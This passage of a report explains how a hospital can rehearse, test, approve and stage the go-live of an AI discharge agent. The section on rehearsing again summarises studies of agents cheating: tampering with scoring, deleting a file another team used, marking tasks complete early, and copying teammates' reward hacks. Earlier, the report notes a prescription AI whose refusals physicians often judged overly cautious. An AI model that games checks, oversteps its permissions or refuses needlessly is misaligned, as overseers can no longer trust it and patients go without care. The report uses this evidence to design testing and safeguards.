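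A live rehearsal shows staff only one of the drafts the agent might have produced. Before the session with Mrs Ellis, the organisers could run her case 50 times in the copy of the EHR. If the agent keeps the old digoxin dose in 30 runs and omits the follow-up blood test in 5, they have two errors worth rehearsing, with saved examples of both.

### Fixing the rules for review before testing them

A hospital that knows its agent's error rate still has to decide which outputs a person should check. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), in *READY or Not*. Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells AI applications to hospitals.

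They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and stated its confidence. Under the oversight policy, answers above a confidence threshold went through automatically and the others went to a human reviewer. The overall success rate is then:

success = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

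The researchers used 375 cases to choose the threshold that needed the least review while reaching a success rate of 81%, the 76% target plus a safety margin. They then applied the same threshold to the other 375 cases. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence limit of its success rate was at least 76%.

The policy sent 29.6% of Claude Sonnet 5's unseen cases to review. The resulting accuracy was 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 85.6%, with a lower limit of 82.6%, so the model qualified. GPT-5.4 was almost as accurate by itself but needed review in 39.2% of cases, because its stated confidence less reliably indicated whether it was right. GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% with very little review, but it failed because its lower limit was 72.5%.

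Testing on unseen cases matters because a threshold chosen to fit one set of cases will usually look better on that set than on the next. Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies qualified with the safety margin, compared with 46% without it.

The 0.90 in the calculation is an assumption, since nobody reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues therefore report the minimum reviewer success rate each system needs to qualify, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A hospital could compare such a minimum with its own reviewers' performance in a simulation centre or a rehearsal.

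READY also assumes that the test cases represent future work and that the agent and its software stay the same. It correctly avoids counting repeated runs of a case as new cases. However, the main protocol of *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), the source of the questions, runs each case only once, so the results provide little evidence of whether a system would give the same answer twice. The basic method treats all failures as equally bad, although users can add a limit on severe ones. A 76% target would be far too low for prescriptions.

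The published test covers only review after the agent has finished. If a doctor corrects the discharge agent's draft halfway through, the later booking and message may change, so the hospital would have to rerun the agent under each policy it wants to compare.

The hospital could apply the central idea to the draft orders without using the software. It might use four weeks of silent-trial drafts to choose a rule, such as having a pharmacist double-check every drug that the kidneys clear, and then test the unchanged rule on the next four weeks of drafts. If the rule fails and the hospital adjusts it, the new rule needs to be tested on a third set of cases, because the second set helped shape it.

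## Fixing what was found and deciding on go-live

Hospitals often don't fix the flaws that simulations reveal. A hospital that rehearses its agent therefore needs a way to track each fault from the debriefing to a tested repair, and rules for which faults must be fixed before go-live.

### From a debriefing note to an owner

The Society for Simulation in Healthcare, a professional body, has published guidance on handling latent safety threats. Its position statement, *Latent Safety Threats* by Washock, Nimmo and colleagues, describes three tiers of practice, from what any hospital can start with to what the best-organised should aim for:

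| Task | Tier 1: Foundational Readiness | Tier 2: Operational Integration | Tier 3: Strategic Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Prompts in every debriefing, and one central log | Trained facilitators and a structured form | Simulations designed around the hospital's safety goals |
| Classify | Simple categories, such as equipment or communication | An established scheme, such as the London Protocol | The same categories as the hospital's incident system, plus a risk rank |
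| Report | To the unit's staff and leaders | Also to quality and safety teams | Into the hospital-wide safety system, which tracks threats over time |
| Follow up | Case by case, and the outcome may stay unknown | Named roles, often with timelines | An owner, a due date and proof that the fix works |
| Retest by simulation | Possible | Occasional, for serious threats | Routine, for the highest-ranked threats |

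The companion document, *Position Statement* by Washock, Nimmo and colleagues, shows how individual faults are handled at each tier. In one example, a team finds that a crash cart has no defibrillation pads. At tier 1, the facilitator tells the charge nurse, who replaces them, which fixes that cart but not the cause. At tier 2, the unit manager also adds pads to the daily cart check. At tier 3, the quality team ranks the threat as high risk and records who must fix it and by when, and the hospital changes its cart policy on every unit.

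The guidance is expert opinion. The working group found no published standards to build on and offers no evidence that tier 3 hospitals fix more threats. Tier 3 calls for validated tools, although the companion document lists a debriefing tool that it describes as not yet validated. But the tiers are meant to be flexible, so a hospital whose simulation programme is at tier 1 could still apply the tier 3 rules on owners, due dates and retesting to its agent.

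### What happened to 278 threats in New Zealand

Three months after each NetworkZ course, Weller and colleagues also asked the local convenors, the clinicians who led the courses, which threats from the course their hospital had resolved. They received answers for 20 of the 67 courses, at 15 hospitals. The answers covered 278 of the 885 threats first reported, and the hospitals had resolved 78 of those 278 (28%).

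| Type of threat | Followed up | Resolved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 46 | 22 | 48% |
| Environment | 33 | 14 | 42% |
| Organisational | 19 | 6 | 32% |
| Tasks | 51 | 14 | 27% |
| Staff | 47 | 11 | 23% |
| Teamwork | 77 | 9 | 12% |
| Other | 5 | 2 | 40% |

Larger hospitals resolved fewer threats. Resolved threats came from hospitals averaging 290 beds, and unresolved ones from hospitals averaging 453. After the researchers adjusted for the type of threat and other factors, the odds of a fix fell by about 20% for each extra 100 beds, though the confidence interval ran from almost no reduction to 35%. The difference between threat types was clearer, with the odds of a fix about ten times as high for equipment as for teamwork (confidence interval 3 to 29).

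Hospitals were not significantly more likely to resolve the more serious threats. They resolved 26% of moderate threats, 30% of high-risk ones and 32% of extreme ones, which left 13 of the 19 extreme threats open. Five researchers had rated the threats using a version of HFMEA, and the hospitals never saw the ratings. The result suggests that hospitals do not fix the most dangerous threats first when nobody tells them which those are, but it leaves open whether ranking would help.

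The true rate could be well below 28%, because convenors who had made progress may have been more likely to reply. If the other hospitals had fixed nothing, the rate for all 885 threats would be 9%. The convenors also judged for themselves whether a threat was resolved, and nobody checked. Three months is short, though, for a change that needs building work or a new policy. Weller and colleagues cite another programme that resolved about 45%, but its methods were too different for a direct comparison.

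### Why the other threats stayed open

The researchers interviewed 15 convenors, most of them nurses and emergency doctors. The convenors found it easy to buy a vest for the team leader, label equipment or move a trolley, but struggled when a fix needed another department. Communication with the blood bank was a recurring problem, and one nurse who asked the head of radiology about lead aprons got no reply. Clinicians who preferred their own protocols for severe allergic reactions resisted attempts to agree on a single one.

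Many convenors had neither the time nor the authority to pursue the list. One emergency doctor said nobody had the job of acting on it, so some of it got lost. Managers could have helped but were often too busy, and reporting a problem as an incident didn't guarantee attention unless someone had already been hurt. Staff left the simulations eager to improve things, but some convenors said months of pressing colleagues for changes could lead to burnout. Successful fixes could also fade, as when teams became less committed to using the vests and role stickers.

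Involving people with authority visibly helped hospitals fix problems. At one hospital, the chief medical officer was a convenor and could take problems straight to the board. At another, the clinical board took up a fault in the procedure for calling the trauma team, which led the hospital to train its administrative staff. Convenors in rural hospitals found it easier to make changes because the same people worked across the whole building.

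### What this implies for agents

No comparable follow-up exists for agents, so these lessons are inferences. The 48% for equipment is probably too optimistic for agents, because New Zealand staff could often fix equipment themselves, while the approval screen that hides a changed dose belongs to a supplier. That supplier may have hundreds of other customers and its own release schedule. The fault would count as equipment on a threat form, but fixing it would be more like persuading another department to make a change.

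Many of the other faults would concern teamwork and responsibility, the type that hospitals resolved least often. For example, a ward may have nobody assigned to correct a message the agent has sent or to check that a wheelchair has arrived, and a new screen will not fix that.

The hospital can assign every fault to a member of its own staff, even when only the supplier can repair it. That person chases the supplier and reports to someone who can delay the launch. The hospital can also look for a temporary measure within its own control. For instance, it may be unable to redesign the approval screen, but it can withdraw the agent's permission to send messages. The hospital has the most bargaining power before go-live, when an unresolved fault can still delay the project and perhaps the payment.

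### Which faults should stop the launch

Nobody appears to have tested go-live rules for hospital agents. The following rules are a proposal, and the hospital should agree on its own version before the first rehearsal so that nobody can tailor the rules to the results.

| Decision | Kind of fault | Example at discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Block go-live | It could seriously harm a patient, and no tested safeguard stops it | A patient receives a wrong dose in a message that nobody can correct |
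| Block go-live | The agent can exceed its permissions, or staff cannot stop it | An agent meant only to book visits can cancel them |
| Allow limited use | It affects only a task or group of patients that the hospital can exclude | The agent misreports bookings, so a clerk makes them instead |
| Allow, with a date for repair | It wastes time but could not plausibly hurt anyone | The agent's summaries are too long |

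A fault without an owner should also block the launch, whatever its score, because the New Zealand results suggest that it will probably still be there three months later. A fault that the supplier has only promised to repair should still count as unrepaired. If the hospital limits what the agent may do, software should enforce the limit.

The people who sign off on go-live should be able to say no without harming their own project. For the discharge agent, they might be the ward's senior doctor, the ward manager, the chief pharmacist, the head of the EHR team and an executive such as the chief medical officer. Any one of them can refuse. The project leader and the supplier present the evidence but do not sign.

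Leaving out someone with a stake in the decision can cause problems after launch. Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic prescription pilot only after it was live, and in April 2026 the board called for its immediate suspension, according to Fierce Healthcare. The state kept the pilot running and later set up a joint working group with the board.

The signatories need five kinds of evidence:

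1. Bench test results for the exact version that will go live.
2. The rate of harmful errors in the silent trial, with its range of uncertainty, beside the rate in clinicians' own orders for the same patients.
3. The catch rate in rehearsals, with the number of different people who took part.
4. A successful retest of every blocking fault.
5. A successful shutdown of the agent and an outage drill.

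The comparison with clinicians' own orders matters because clinicians already make mistakes. If one harmful order from the agent gets past the doctor each month, the agent might make the ward safer or much more dangerous, depending on how many harmful orders get through now.

A retest should check the whole process, not just the part that failed. In another example from the companion document, a team finds a dead battery in a video laryngoscope, a camera used to guide a breathing tube into the airway. The simplest retest checks whether the device switches on. The most thorough simulates how staff stock, charge and check the devices and what they do when one fails. Likewise, after a supplier adds a warning to the agent's approval screen, the hospital should retest with a different drug and a doctor who has not seen the earlier sessions. Otherwise the doctor may catch the error by remembering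 it rather than by seeing the warning.

### Releasing the agent in stages

Even good results leave much uncertain, so it makes sense to begin with close supervision and loosen it gradually. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is one example, although only its first phase had begun when officials and the company last described it. In the two phases described earlier, physicians first check every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, then check renewals afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) also describes a third phase, in which physicians review only a random sample. Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in each phase before the next begins.

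Accounts of the first threshold differ. Fortune (2026) reports it as 250 renewals for each category of medication rather than 250 patients in all, and counting by category could require many times more cases. A hospital should therefore write down exactly what it is counting. Counts alone are also weak evidence about rare harm, since 250 discharges without a harmful error would still be compatible with about 35 harmful errors a year on the invented ward.

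The written terms are useful models too. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report every month how often physicians agreed with the AI, with separate figures for renewals the AI accepted and those it refused. Doctronic must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. Changes to the safety protocol need the state's written approval, and either side can end the agreement at any time.

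The early results show why a hospital needs to know how an agreement rate was calculated and which version of the system it describes. Alongside the 91% agreement mentioned earlier, the company reports a figure of 97%, which counts a case as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician saw only cases that the first had not approved, so the extra review could raise the figure but not lower it. Physicians also judged 31% of the system's clinical refusals overly cautious, and a co-founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but the 91% would then describe an older version.

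The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has acknowledged that it lacks robust evidence of benefit, because it scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. It also received an outside security report of possible weaknesses under deliberate attack. The pilot at first relied on the supplier's own staff as reviewers, which a hospital should avoid. Utah's wider programme now includes outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

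For the discharge agent, the first stage would be stricter than the original design, in which bookings and messages go out unchecked. For each of the day's eight patients, someone would approve all 10 orders, the booking and the message. At 30 seconds each, those 96 items would take 48 minutes. In the second stage, bookings could go out at once and a clerk would check them all the same day. In the third, the clerk would check one in ten.

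Sampling would be almost useless against some faults. At the rate assumed earlier for bookings that fail unnoticed, a one-in-ten sample would catch one about every seven years. A simple program that compares every booking the agent reports with the clinic's calendar would catch far more. Sampling is more useful for common faults and for judgements that software can't make, such as whether a message is clear. It may never be suitable for orders for drugs that are dangerous at the wrong dose.

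The hospital should also decide in advance what would send the agent back a stage. Otherwise, staff will have grown used to the time the agent saves and will see each new error as an exception.

### When to rehearse again

A test result applies only to the system as the hospital tested it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* points out that a new model version, edited instructions or updated source documents can change an AI feature's behaviour even when the visible software around it stays the same.

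Changing the model can greatly change how often an agent cheats. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

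Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. A discharge agent might similarly mark an equipment order complete before anyone has arranged delivery. The scenarios were not clinical, so the rates do not predict behaviour on a ward. But they are a good reason not to assume that a newer or cheaper model from the same developer will behave like the old one.

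New instructions can also have unexpected effects. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks with and without orders not to cheat. The strictest wording reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but increased it in four models. Some of those increases may be chance, since each model had only 23 runs per wording. Still, a hospital that adds a safety reminder to its agent's instructions should test whether the reminder helps.

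Adding a second agent may matter even more. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still did. If one hospital agent can read another's log, it may copy a bad action even after that action was blocked.

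The evidence above concerns models, instructions and added agents. The other rows in this table are inferences from how the ward's checks work.

| Change | Repeat first | New live rehearsal? |
|---|---|---|
| Model or model version | All bench tests and a short silent trial | Yes |
| Instructions to the agent | All bench tests, with several runs of each case | If the drafts, the messages or the order of steps change |
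| Wider permissions | Tests of the access limits | Yes, for the new action |
| A second agent | Bench tests of the whole chain | Yes |
| EHR version | Tests of connections and alerts | If the approval screen or a connection changes |
| Staffing | Nothing on the agent itself | If someone who checks its work leaves or takes on more patients |

The supplier's contract should require notice of every change and let the hospital keep the old version while it tests the new one. The hospital can also run a few fixed test cases every day, which may reveal an unannounced change.

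### The decision on the invented ward

Suppose the hospital has held 12 live rehearsals of its discharge agent. Ten included a wrong order, each with a different covering doctor, and eight of the ten doctors caught the error. The doctor who reviewed Mrs Ellis's drafts missed it. The pharmacist corrected her digoxin dose, but her message still gave the old dose and nobody knew how to change it. In the other two sessions, the agent reported a booking that the clinic's software had rejected, and nobody arranged delivery of a wheelchair.

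The signatories could record their decision on one page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Let the agent draft orders, book visits, message patients and order equipment on one 28-bed ward |
| Version | Model, instructions, permissions and EHR version as listed in the attached file |
| Harmful errors | Agent: 4 in 2,240 silent-trial drafts. Clinicians' own orders for the same patients: 3 |
| Catch rate | Doctors stopped 8 of 10 wrong orders; the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97% |
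| Shutdown and outage | The engineer stopped the agent with no later actions; staff finished the open discharges by hand |
| Blocking fault, now repaired | Messages went out before approval, and nobody could correct them. They now wait for the doctor, and a named nurse on each shift phones patients about errors. Two new teams passed the retest |
| Open fault: hidden chart changes | Owner: head of the EHR team. Supplier's repair due in 60 days. Until then, the EHR withdraws the agent's drafts if the drug chart changes after the agent reads it, and staff prepare that discharge by hand |
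| Open fault: false booking reports | Owner: clinic manager. A clerk makes all bookings until the repair passes a retest |
| Open fault: equipment deliveries | Owner: head of therapy. The agent has no permission to order equipment |
| **Decision** | **Limited go-live: draft orders and patient messages only** |
| Supervision | A doctor approves every order and message; a pharmacist independently rechecks one approved discharge a day |
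| Next review | After 250 discharges, or about six weeks if the agent handles six a day |
| Stop at once if | A harmful error reaches a patient, the agent exceeds its permissions, or the ward cannot staff the checks |
| Still unknown | Whether doctors will stay alert after months of mostly correct drafts, and whether patients will do better |
| Approval lapses if | The model, instructions, permissions, EHR version or staffing changes before the hospital has repeated the required tests |
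| Signed by | Senior ward doctor, ward manager, chief pharmacist, head of the EHR team, chief medical officer |
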